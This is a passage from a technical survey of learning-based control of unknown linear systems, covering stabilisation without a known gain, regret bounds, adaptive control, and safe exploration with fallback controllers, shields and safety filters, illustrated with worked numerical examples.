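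A random gain also avoids a case in which least squares fails. If A + BK is 1.1 times the identity, all components of the state grow at the same rate, so the state soon points in one direction and the data contain too little information about the other directions. A random gain produces such a matrix with probability zero.

The theorem gives the length of the phase but no bound on the state. Lale and colleagues presume that the state grows exponentially with time. A random gain stabilises the scalar system with probability 0.31. A gain of 1 gives a closed-loop factor of 1.15, which multiplies the state by 16 in 20 steps and by 1.2 million in 100. A growing state makes the estimate of a + bK very accurate, so the phase could be short. But the required length depends on constants of the unknown system, so the designer cannot calculate when to stop. *Randomized Algorithms for Data-Driven Stabilization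 of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2019) uses simulations to compare how long such methods take.

### Controlling the system while learning to stabilise it

Lale and colleagues try to keep costs down from the first step. Their algorithm, StabL, applies the gain that is optimal for the most favourable model still compatible with the data, and adds Gaussian noise of constant strength to all inputs for the first T_w steps. The noise covers directions that the favourable model would leave unexplored. StabL keeps every gain for at least

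(2/γ) log(2√2 κ)

steps, where κ and γ are the strong-stability constants defined earlier. This acts as a dwell time for learned gains. For κ = 2 and γ = 0.1 it is 35 steps. The designer has to supply bounds on κ, γ and the size of A and B, but no gain and no sign for b.

Once the noise stops and the state has had time to settle, its size is of order √(log t) with high probability. Before that, the bound on its size is of order (n + m)^{n+m}. This is about 47,000 for three states and three inputs, and 9 trillion for the simplified Tennessee Eastman model, which has eight states and four inputs.

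The simulated transients were far smaller. Lale and colleagues ran each of four methods 200 times, with 200 steps per run, on the marginally unstable data-centre system. The table gives the largest state norm reached in a run.

| Method | Average over all runs | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| StabL | 13 | 22 |
| Certainty equivalence, fading noise | 20 | 35 |
| Certainty equivalence, constant noise | 3,300 | 66,000 |
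| Favourable model, no added noise | 9,600 | 180,000 |

For the last two methods, the worst ten runs account for almost all of the average. StabL's advantage was much smaller on a linear model of a Boeing 747 in flight, where its average peak was 34, compared with 46 to 50 for certainty equivalence.

### An exponential price for starting from nothing

No algorithm can remove the exponential term in general. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that for every controller that isn't given a stabilising gain, there is a system on which its regret is at least 2^{cL}, for some constant c > 0. L is the sum of the number of states, the number of inputs multiplied by the number of steps needed to steer the state to zero, and bounds on the matrices, the cost and the difficulty of control. The result also covers randomised controllers, and it holds without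 noise and when the inputs can act on every state.

To see where the growth comes from, suppose B is the identity and there is no noise. At each step, the controller learns what A does to one vector, the current state. If the state points in a new direction, many matrices A fit all the data so far. For any moderate input, at least one of them doubles the state and turns it in another new direction, while a very large input makes the state large by itself. With n state variables, this can go on for about n steps, so the state can reach roughly 2^n. That is about 1,000 for n = 10 and 10¹⁵ for n = 50.

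With a stabilising gain K_0, the known regret bounds grow only polynomially with the number of states and inputs, so knowing K_0 can reduce regret by an exponential amount.

For quadratic costs, Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm with regret of order 2^{O(L log L)} plus √T times a polynomial in L. Because an adversary may choose the disturbances, the algorithm identifies the system with inputs large enough to dominate them. According to Lale and colleagues, these inputs would be about 10²⁸ on the data-centre system. StabL's regret bound has the same form, with (n + m)^{n+m} T_w in place of the exponential term. In the earliest bound, by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, the exponential factor multiplies √T instead of being added to it, so the newer bounds are much better for long runs. But with eight states and four inputs, √T exceeds 12¹² only after about 10²⁶ steps, leaving out other factors.

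Stabilisation can also require exponentially many samples, whatever the size of the state. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) proves this for some systems with fewer inputs than states, including common ones resembling chains of integrators. For systems bounded away from uncontrollability, the number of samples needed is at most exponential in the controllability index, which is the number of steps the inputs need to reach every state. *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) finds similar classes of systems when the controller is learned from data collected beforehand.

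An accurate model may not be enough either. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) constructs systems that are easy to identify, because noise excites every mode, but still take exponentially many samples to stabilise. The scalar system suggests how this can happen. With a = 1.05, no gain stabilises both b = 0.001 and b = −0.001, although the two values differ by only 0.002.

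All of these lower bounds concern the worst system in a class, and the simulations above show that ordinary systems can be much easier.

### Correcting the controller after every step

Fisher and Annaswamy need neither a stabilising gain nor probing for stability. They use direct adaptive control, in which the controller tries to make the plant behave like a chosen stable system and adjusts its parameters after every prediction error. The designer must know a stable matrix A_m and a matrix B_m with

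A_m = A + B_m Θ_A and B = B_m Θ_B

for some unknown Θ_A and Θ_B. This condition, called matched uncertainty, says that the plant differs from the target only in ways that the inputs can cancel. It always holds in the data-centre example, because each heat source has its own cooling device. In Lu and Mo's two-state example, A = [0.8, 1; 0, 0.8] and B = [0; 1], the input does not reach the first state directly, so the designer would have to know the top row of A exactly. Fisher and Annaswamy point out that many physical systems meet the condition in continuous time. After sampling with a short time step Δt, the unmatched errors are of order Δt², compared with Δt for the matched ones.

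The designer also needs bounded convex sets that contain Θ_A and Θ_B, and every matrix in the second set must be invertible. In the scalar case this again means knowing the sign of b, because a convex set that contains both positive and negative values also contains zero. The designer does not need to know the size of b well enough to choose a single gain that works.

At each step, the controller applies the input that would produce the target system if its estimates were correct. It then moves the estimates by

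(prediction error) × (x_t, u_t)' / max(μ_0, ‖x_t‖² + ‖u_t‖²)

and projects them back onto the known sets. The constant μ_0 only prevents division by a number close to zero.

In the earlier scalar example, the wrong estimates were 0.93 and 0.04. With a target factor of zero and a state of 1.5, the controller applies an input of −34.9 and predicts a next state of zero. Without noise, the actual next state is −1.91. The update moves the estimates to 0.928 and 0.095, with almost all of the change in b because the input was so much larger than the state. The new gain is −9.8, which makes the true closed-loop factor 0.07 and the following state −0.14.

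This works in general because prediction errors cannot stay large relative to the state. Without noise, each update at a large state reduces the estimate's squared distance from the true parameters by at least the squared prediction error divided by ‖x_t‖² + ‖u_t‖². The initial distance is finite, so the squares of these relative errors have a finite sum. Once the relative errors are small, the stability of the target system outweighs them, even if the estimates are still wrong. Noise complicates the proof, but its effect is small when the state is large.

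Fisher and Annaswamy prove that the state and input have Gaussian-type tails with a bound that holds at all times, so their largest values up to time t grow at most like √(log t). They give no numerical value for that bound, so the size of the first transient remains unknown. A slower outer loop replaces the target with the estimated optimal closed loop, which does require probing. The k-th target lasts for a number of steps proportional to k, up to logarithms, while the probing power and the squared parameter error both fall like 1/k. Each target therefore adds about the same regret. There are about √T targets by step T, so the total regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, with a chosen high probability.

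In simulations on the data-centre system, the method did as well as ordinary certainty equivalence when both started from a stabilising gain with plenty of probing. From a gain that was not stabilising, it quickly brought the state under control, while the other methods first incurred the large costs described earlier. All the methods could use the matched structure, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the plots show only medians and the middle 60 per cent of 1,000 runs, so they would not show rare blow-ups like those that dominate the averages in Lale and colleagues' table.

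### Estimates that settle on a wrong model

Guo's weighted least squares (1996) does not need a known stabilising gain. It gives each data point a weight that falls slowly as the total squared size of past states and inputs grows. Its main property is self-convergence, which means the estimates always approach some limit, even if the data contain little information, though that limit may not be the true parameters. *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (Zhang, Wahlberg and Zhang, 2026) builds on this property.

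A controller can keep the state bounded even if its estimates converge to the wrong values. In the earlier example, a certainty-equivalent controller got stuck at the gain −5 with the wrong estimates a = 1.77 and b = 0.244. At that gain, the estimated model correctly predicts the real closed-loop factor of 0.55. The gain is optimal for the estimated model and therefore stabilises it, so the real loop is stable too. The gain remains suboptimal forever, but the state stays bounded. Convergence also means that the gain eventually stops changing, which rules out endless switching between stabilising gains.

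Zhang and colleagues extend this to systems of the form

x_{t+1} = f(A x_t + B u_t) + w_t

where f is a known increasing function and A and B are unknown. One example is a recurrent neural network, whose activation function is f. They prove that, with probability one, the long-run average of ‖x_t‖^γ is finite if the noise has a bounded moment of the same order γ, for any γ > 2. 

For example, if the noise has a bounded fourth moment, the average fourth power of the state is finite. The result holds with or without probing. For γ = 4, it allows individual states of order t^{1/4}, so the guarantee is weaker than the log t bounds for controllers with a fallback.

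Stability is easy when f is bounded, as in a network with sigmoid activations, because the next state is then a bounded value plus noise, whatever the controller does. Zhang and colleagues assume the noise is also bounded in this case. The theorem is more informative for functions such as the leaky ReLU, which grows linearly in both directions.

Instead of a gain for the true system, the controller needs a method for computing a stabilising controller for every model in a known convex set. For linear systems, solving the Riccati equation is such a method, provided that every model in the set can be stabilised, so the scalar case again requires knowing the sign of b. For nonlinear systems, finding a method may be the hard part. The printed algorithm also has a gap, because it projects any estimate that leaves the known set onto a ball around the true parameters, which are unknown.

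To make the estimates converge to the true values, Zhang and colleagues add probing noise whose size shrinks as t^{−b}. If the noise has only four bounded moments, b must be below 1/24, so after a million steps the probing noise is still more than half its original size.

### Restarts, and a parameter that could be any number

The problem is easier if the system can be restarted for each trial, which isn't possible for a plant that runs continuously. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2025) studies a noiseless system that starts each trial from a random state of limited size. Over a finite number of steps, even a destabilising gain has a finite cost, so the learner can compare gains by cost alone. It tunes the gain for the last step first and works backwards. Each trial starts at the step being tuned and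 uses the already tuned gains for the later steps, so a bad gain acts for only one step. The number of trials needed for an error of ε in the final gain grows like 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling unknown linear dynamics with almost optimal regret*, consider a single run in which one parameter can be any real number. The state q moves in continuous time,

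dq = (aq + u) dt + dW

where W is Brownian motion, and the cost is the integral of q² + u² up to a fixed time. The rule u = −kq stabilises the system only if a is below k, so no gain works for every a.

An obvious strategy for large a is to apply no input at first, estimate a from how fast the state grows, and then use the gain for that estimate. The expected cost of this strategy explodes unless the state starts out very large. The gain is about −2 times the estimate, so the system is stable as long as the estimate exceeds a/2. An estimate below a/2 has a probability that is exponentially small in a, but it leads to a cost that is exponentially large in a. The small probability outweighs the large cost only when the initial state is so large that noise matters very little.

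Carruth and colleagues fix the strategy by adding a limit on the state. When |q| reaches a chosen level, the controller stops, re-estimates a from the now large state, and uses the new gain. This state check triggers new learning instead of a switch to a known fallback gain. It works because the controller monitors the state continuously. In discrete time, a system with a = 1,000 multiplies the state by 1,000 before the controller can respond.

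With this device, Carruth and colleagues reduce the problem for all real a to one where a lies in a bounded interval, while increasing worst-case regret by an arbitrarily small amount. For the bounded problem, the best strategy treats a as if it came from a certain probability distribution over finitely many values. This optimality result assumes that a partial differential equation has a smooth solution of moderate size, for which they have numerical evidence but no proof.

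### When yesterday's fallback no longer works

All the guarantees for controllers with a fallback assume that A and B never change. In the scalar system with b = 0.1, the fallback gain of −2 is stabilising only while a is below 1.2. With a = 1.05, it is stabilising only while b is above 0.025, so it fails if the actuator loses four-fifths of its strength. The learned gain of −10.5 still works if a rises to 1.2 or the actuator weakens by that much, but it fails if b doubles, while the fallback gain remains comfortably stabilising. A small gain protects against a system that responds more strongly to control than expected, but gives little protection if the system becomes more unstable or responds more weakly.

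A safety check can then destabilise the system. Suppose a rises to 1.5, where the learned gain gives a closed-loop factor of 0.45 but the fallback gives 1.3. If an alarm occurs near step 1,000, with the state just above the threshold of log t = 6.9, the fallback takes the state to about 96 in ten steps. The state stays above the threshold, so the check keeps the fallback on.

The controller would also be slow to learn the new dynamics, because ordinary least squares gives old data the same weight as new. If a rises from 1.05 to 1.5 after 10,000 steps and all steps are equally informative, the estimate is still only 1.09 after 1,000 more. Probing with variance t^{−1/2} has also faded to a thousandth of its initial power by step one million, so a change in b would take a long time to detect. Fisher and Annaswamy argue that earlier methods cannot simply forget old data, because their stability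 depends on accurate estimates. They expect their own method to tolerate forgetting because its stability does not depend on accurate estimates, but they leave systems that change over time to future work.

In *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters*, Bartos, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove stability for linear systems whose unknown parameters change over time. At every step, their controller adjusts its estimates slightly in the direction that reduces the latest prediction error, then applies the optimal gain for the new estimates. It uses no probing or fallback. The proof assumes that the system matrices are a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, and that the parameters stay in a known convex set. Each parameter value in the set must give a system that some gain can stabilise, but the same gain doesn't have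 to work for all of them.

If the set and the step size are small enough and the disturbances are bounded, the state stays bounded, and

Σ‖x_t‖² ≤ c_1‖x_0‖² + c_2‖initial parameter error‖² + c_3 Σ‖w_t‖² + c_4 Σ‖change in parameters‖

A single jump in the parameters thus adds a fixed amount to the bound, no matter when it happens, while parameters that keep changing add to it at every step.

The set must be small because the step size and the bound on the state depend on each other. A fixed step size overshoots when the state is large, so the step has to be of order 1/X², where X is a bound on the state. But smaller steps correct errors more slowly, which raises the bound on the squared state to a constant plus a multiple of d²X², where d is the diameter of the set. If d is small enough, this stays below X² for a large enough X, and the assumed bound holds. Fisher and Annaswamy avoid the problem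 by dividing each update by the squared size of the state and input, but their method requires the matched structure.

Bartos and colleagues give no usable formula for how small the set has to be. They tested the controller on a simulated planar quadrotor with unknown wind and an unknown moment of inertia, whose inverse could lie between 50 and 500. The initial estimate was 100 and the true value was 250. The initial gain alone failed to stabilise the quadrotor. When the controller adapted, the quadrotor settled when the wind died down and stayed under control when the wind kept switching direction.

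## Do these guarantees amount to safe exploration?

The guarantees so far bound how fast the state can grow, but many machines have a limit that the state must never cross, such as a wall or the temperature at which a part fails. In reinforcement learning, safe exploration means respecting such a limit during learning as well as after it. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give the example of a self-driving car that must not hit anything while it is still learning how to respond to unknown wind and friction.

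Definitions of safe exploration differ in strictness. Many methods treat the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, which limits the learner's expected total penalty for violations. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that a learner can stay within such a limit and still have rare disasters. They require the system to avoid every failure state at all times with probability one.

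A bound of order log t satisfies neither definition, because it grows indefinitely. In a linear system with unlimited input, a large state hurts performance, but the fallback controller can always bring it back down. When the input is limited, the controller may never be able to do so.

### A plant with a point of no return

Take a plant with a = 1.1 and b = 1 whose input cannot exceed 1 in size:

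x_{t+1} = 1.1 x_t + u_t + w_t, with |u_t| ≤ 1

Without control, a state of x grows by 0.1x per step, and the input can remove at most 1. The two balance at x = 10, and above that the state grows even under full correction. Without noise, a fallback controller with a gain of −0.5 and its input capped at ±1 recovers every state below 10, but slowly near that limit. It takes 46 steps to bring a state of 9.9 below 2.

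With C_x = 1, the log t threshold in Wang and Janson's state check passes 10 at about step 22,000, which is six hours at one step per second. After that, the check accepts states from which the fallback cannot return, and any alarm comes too late for the fallback to work. The earlier proof of the log t bound fails here because it requires the fallback to shrink x'P_0x by a fixed factor from every state, and the shrinkage approaches zero as the state approaches 10.

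With noise, the check becomes dangerous earlier. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with unit variance and the state is 9 at step 10,000, where the threshold is 9.2. Under full correction, the gap between the state and 10 grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, so later disturbances matter less. All the disturbances together have the same effect as a single initial disturbance with a standard deviation of 2.18. The gap starts at only 1, so the state escapes for good with probability at least 0.32, whatever the controller does from then on.

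Even from a state of zero, the gap of 10 is only 4.6 standard deviations, so the chance of permanent escape is about 2 in a million. From any other state, the chance is at least as high in one of the two directions. Because this minimum applies again at every moment of the run, the state eventually escapes with probability one under any controller.

The controller can keep the state within a fixed limit if the noise is bounded. If |w_t| is at most 0.5, for example, the limit can be ±5, because full correction reduces a state of 5 to 4.5 and the noise adds at most 0.5. A check with a constant threshold of 3.18 guarantees this limit. The worst possible learned input, +1, raises a state of 3.18 to 4.5 before noise, and above the threshold the fallback applies full correction. A good learned gain, such as −1.1, keeps the state within ±0.5 and never triggers an alarm. A threshold of log t exceeds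 3.18 from step 25, so it does not guarantee the limit. The constant threshold works only because the designer knows the noise bound and has good estimates of a and b.

### Margins for everything the controller does not know

*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) studies the linear quadratic problem with limits of this kind. The state and the input must satisfy linear inequalities for every noise sequence within a known bound. The state starts near zero, and the controller starts with a set of models that contains the true one. This set must be small enough that one known gain stabilises every model in it. Some linear policy must also satisfy the limits with some margin.

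Their controller computes each input as a weighted sum of recent disturbances, which it reconstructs from its prediction errors. The state is then approximately a weighted sum of disturbances, so its largest possible value follows from the noise bound and the weights. This turns the limits into linear inequalities on the policy's weights, so the controller can find the best safe policy with a quadratic program.

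Since the model is uncertain, the controller tightens the limits before solving the program. For example, suppose the plant with limited input has a state limit of 5 and a noise bound of 0.5, and the estimates of a and b may each be wrong by 0.05. At a state of 4 with an input of 1, the model error can shift the next state by up to 0.25. If the controller also adds probing noise of up to 0.2, the planned next state must stay below 5 − 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 4.05. No margin can cover Gaussian probing noise, which is unbounded, so Li and colleagues use a bounded distribution, such as a uniform one.

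Another margin covers changes of policy. Two policies that each respect the limits can violate them when the controller switches between them, because the old policy still affects the state. Switching between two stabilising gains can cause instability in a similar way, but Li and colleagues change the policy gradually instead of using a dwell time. The controller finds an intermediate policy that is safe under both the old and the new margins, then moves in small steps to that policy and on to the new one.

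Li and colleagues prove regret of order T^{2/3}, up to logarithms, relative to the best linear policy that satisfies the limits. The input limits hold with certainty, and the state limits hold throughout with probability at least 1 − p, where the designer chooses p. The rate is worse than the √T of the unconstrained problem because of the margins. Without limits, a small error in the gain adds regret proportional only to its square. But the best constrained policy often lies right at a limit, and backing away from it adds regret in direct proportion to the margin. An episode of n steps includes about n^{2/3} steps of probing, which leaves a model error of order n^{−1/3}. A per-step loss proportional to that error adds up to about n^{2/3} over the episode, roughly the same as the regret from probing.

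The controller stops probing for the rest of each episode. If it kept adding noise, it would also have to keep the corresponding margin, and both would raise the cost.

### When a limit speeds up learning

Schiffer and Janson recover the √T rate for systems with one state and one input. Their noise may be unbounded, as long as its tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones and the controller knows its distribution. Because no fixed limit on the state can hold forever under such noise, they limit the expected next state instead:

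D_L ≤ a x_t + b u_t ≤ D_U

For bounded noise, this is equivalent to a hard limit on the state itself.

The guarantees compare the controller with truncated linear policies. Such a policy applies u = Kx unless that would take the expected next state past a limit, in which case it applies the input that puts the expected next state exactly on that limit. Ordinary linear policies would be a poor comparison because, under unbounded noise, only the gain −a/b keeps the expected next state within the limits from every state, by always making it zero.

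The algorithm starts with intervals that contain a and b, and with an initial controller that keeps the expected next state at least b/log T inside the limits. It runs this controller for about √T steps, randomly adding or subtracting 1/log T from each input. This probing is safe because it moves the next state by exactly the available margin. Later, the algorithm computes at each step which inputs are safe for every model that is still plausible. If the planned input is outside this range, it applies the nearest safe one. The probability that any step violates the limits falls faster than 1/T.

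A limit can improve the data because it forces the controller to depart from its usual gain. Take the scalar system with a = 1.05, b = 0.1, a usual gain of −1.53 and a limit of 2 on the expected next state. At a state of 3, the usual input of −4.6 would give an expected next state of 2.7, so the controller has to apply −11.5 instead. The difference of 6.9 helps to separate b from a, which data under a fixed gain cannot do. Its square is 48, so this one step provides roughly as much information about b as 48 steps of probing with unit variance. The controller needs this input for safety anyway, so it gets the information without extra probing.

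If the noise is large compared with the limits, such corrections happen in a constant fraction of steps. The errors in both a and b then fall like 1/√t, much faster than under fading probing. The loss at each step is still proportional to the error, so the total loss over T steps grows only like √T.

When the noise is small compared with the limits, corrections are too rare to speed up learning, but the limits also hardly matter. The controller can use the best unconstrained gain with occasional corrections. At each step, the probability of a correction is at most of order T^{−1/4}, and each correction adds regret of a similar order, so the total regret over T steps is again of order √T. With very loose limits, the problem becomes the ordinary unconstrained one, so no algorithm can beat √T in general.

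The approach relies on the controller being able to return the system to the safe range in one step. This may be impossible when the system has several states and few inputs, and Schiffer and Janson note that safety under unbounded noise then has no clear definition.

### Limits that hold with a chosen probability

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) extends the √T rate to any number of states and inputs by requiring each linear limit on the state and input to hold only with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. The noise is Gaussian, and for a Gaussian variable with mean zero, this requirement limits the variance. For example, if a state with mean zero must stay below 5 with probability 0.99, its standard deviation can be at most about 2.15.

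The controller starts with the noise covariance, an upper bound on the norm of A and B, and a stabilising linear policy that satisfies the limits with a margin. It first adds random inputs to this policy for about √T steps. It then chooses policies by solving for the joint covariance of state and input, using the semidefinite program of Cohen and colleagues with variance limits added. The program's solution is optimistic, so it may violate the true limits.

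The controller therefore mixes the optimistic covariance with that of the known fallback policy, using just enough of the fallback to guarantee that the mixture is safe for every plausible model. The fallback's share shrinks as the estimates improve. If the chosen covariance requires random inputs, the variance limits already account for them, so the probing needs no separate margin.

The limits apply at every step, so the actual covariance has to follow the chosen one closely. The controller therefore moves only a fraction of order 1/√T of the way to a new target at each step. It also ignores the most recent data, up to a delay of order log T. This means that, conditional on the older data, the recent gains are fixed and the state is exactly Gaussian, as the variance calculation requires.

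The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, since with δ = 0.01 and one step per second it allows an average of 864 violations a day. That may be acceptable for a limit on room temperature, but not for one that prevents collisions with a wall. Hutchinson and colleagues also apply the same kind of limit to the input, because Gaussian noise can make a linear policy produce arbitrarily large inputs. In the plant with |u| ≤ 1, the actuator would clip any input beyond that range, and the calculation would no longer hold.

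### Backup controllers in reinforcement learning

Engineers also use trusted controllers as backups for systems that are far from linear. The Simplex architecture combines a simple safe controller with a high-performance one that has no guarantees, and a monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems were running. Wang and Janson's controller fits this description, with the fallback gain as the safe controller and the two norm checks as the monitor.

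The monitor may also examine the proposed action, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). It can then intervene before the state becomes large, as Lu and Mo's check on the learned input sometimes does. However, identifying dangerous actions requires some model of their consequences.

Shields get this knowledge from a finite model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions and another that replaces the learner's chosen action if it is unsafe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if some strategy keeps the system safe forever, whatever the environment does. In the plant with limited input and bounded noise, the safe states are those between −5 and 5.

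A shield is easy to obtain when the model is exact. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program generates the model directly from a simulated grid world, where an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava or avoids an adversary. The program computes the shield once, before training starts. A controller on a real plant doesn't have this direct access to the dynamics.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced a predictive safety filter for systems with continuous states and inputs. The filter uses a model learned from data, and accounts for the model's errors, to check whether a proposed input is safe. It changes the input if it is not. The learner can then treat the filtered system as unconstrained, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it.

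### When to hand over to the backup

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that all start from a known backup policy. From any state in a region called the recoverable set, this policy must bring the system to a terminal set within a fixed time, without violating the limits, and then keep it there.

Model predictive shielding simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup controller from the resulting state. If the simulated path is safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup acts. In the plant with limited input and bounded noise, an input passes if |1.1x + u| is at most 4.5, so at a state of 4 the filter accepts any input from −1 to 0.1. The constant threshold of 3.18 would trigger the fallback at this state even if the learned input were good.

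A second filter, gatekeeper, also checks whether a later switch would be safe. This matters when the system must pass through a place where the backup would fail. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup drove the robot into the pocket. Under model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it retreated once, then left the pocket when the simulation showed that it could reach the goal, which also counted as a safe place to stop.

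The table shows how often each filter left the task controller in charge, averaged over five trials.

| Filter | Hallway | Reached the goal | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

The backup control barrier function adjusts the input just enough to keep the state in the recoverable set. On the motorway, both this filter and model predictive shielding made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear, because their test for safety was whether the backup lane change would work.

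All three filters depend on the accuracy of their models. If the model of the plant with limited input has a = 1.05 instead of 1.1, the calculated safe range is ±10, twice the true one. A filter with this model would let the state reach 7, where a run of bad noise can push it out of control even if the controller applies its maximum input. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. Their remedy is a second optimisation problem that allows constraint violations but penalises them. It always has a solution, and under the model's assumptions it steers the system back to where the original filter works.

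### Does a safety filter make the learner worse?

A filter that blocks too much can exclude the best policy, just as a gain limit set below the optimal gain does. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not prevent the learner from reaching the best safe policy in the long run. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set in which it can remain safe forever. All safe actions stay available, so the best safe policy does too. The learner can treat the filter as part of its environment, and if its algorithm finds the best policy in ordinary problems without a filter, it also finds the best safe policy with one. The system stays safe at every step of training, however bad the actions the learner proposes.

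They tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall, and trained each method five times per task. One filter simulated the backup after each proposed action and checked that the car would stop safely. It prevented every violation. A second filter used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered methods. By the end of training, the filtered learners performed at least as well as the others, and the simulation-based filter also sped up learning on the circling task.

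The count of zero covers only the training of the task policy. Oh and colleagues had already trained the backup in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, so the backup did not come from safe exploration. The test shows that a learner can explore safely once it has a good backup.

### Expanding a certified region

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) start with a policy known to be safe only in a small region. They model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction an error bar. They use a Lyapunov function to find a region from which the system returns to its target under every plausible model. The algorithm collects data only where every next state within the error bars stays in this region. As the error bars shrink, it improves the policy and certifies a larger region. *Safe Learning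 of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already shown how to learn such a region by experiment while staying inside it with high probability.

For the plant with limited input, suppose the noise bound is 0.5 and the controller knows b but knows only that a lies between 1 and 1.3. It can then be certain of holding only states within ±1.67. If data collected there narrow the range for a to between 1.05 and 1.15, the region grows to ±3.33. With a known exactly, the region reaches ±5, and no further data can enlarge it. The log t threshold also grows over time, but its schedule does not depend on what the controller has learned about recovery.

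The theorem requires a bound on how irregular the unknown part of the dynamics can be. If the designer sets this bound too low, the error bars are too narrow and the certified region may be too large. For a linear system, the assumption that A and B are constant takes the place of this bound.

### Backups that are themselves learned

For a walking robot, engineers may not have a backup that is proven to work. Several recent methods train a backup. *SAFTER* (2026), a method for training policies together with a filter, reports that Rabiee and Safari trained a neural backup in 2025 to enlarge the region from which a system can recover. It also cites work from 2026 on backups for systems with limited inputs.

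*FAITH* (2026) tests which parts of such training matter. In one experiment, the safety rate was 97.7 per cent when the filter was trained without data from the backup's own runs, compared with 100 per cent for a new task policy trained through the finished filter. This is probably because the filter had to evaluate the backup in situations missing from its training data. A controller that rarely uses its fallback has a similar problem if the plant changes, because it collects little data on how the fallback now performs.

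The same tests show that the task policy should learn with the filter in place, because otherwise it does not adapt to the corrections and performs worse. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the policy learns to avoid actions that the filter would override.

Without this adaptation, the state can stay near the filter's boundary. Suppose a bad policy always proposes +1 in the plant with limited input. Without noise, the filter that requires |1.1x + u| ≤ 4.5 keeps the state between 2.5 and 4.5 indefinitely, as the policy pushes it up and the backup brings it down, which is safe but useless. The filter doesn't need a dwell time to keep the state bounded, because it checks at every step that the backup still works. A dwell time would only reduce the switching between the policy and the backup.

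### What a linear fallback does not have to prove

For a linear system with unlimited input, the fallback works from every state, so a designer can set the alarm threshold without checking whether recovery is still possible. On other systems, the fallback needs a certified region, and the alarm must come early enough that the next state stays in that region under any action by the learned controller and any noise the designer allows for. The counterpart of the dwell time is the time the backup needs to reach its terminal set. Kim and colleagues allowed 12 seconds for this in the hallway simulation. A filter that checks only a few steps ahead could approve a manoeuvre that fails later.

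Even a good backup controller cannot meet every safety goal from every state. In *FAITH*, a robot has to keep its body out of a forbidden region while someone pushes it. It stays upright if the push is moderate, but if the push is too hard, it lets itself fall away from the region while protecting its head and hands.
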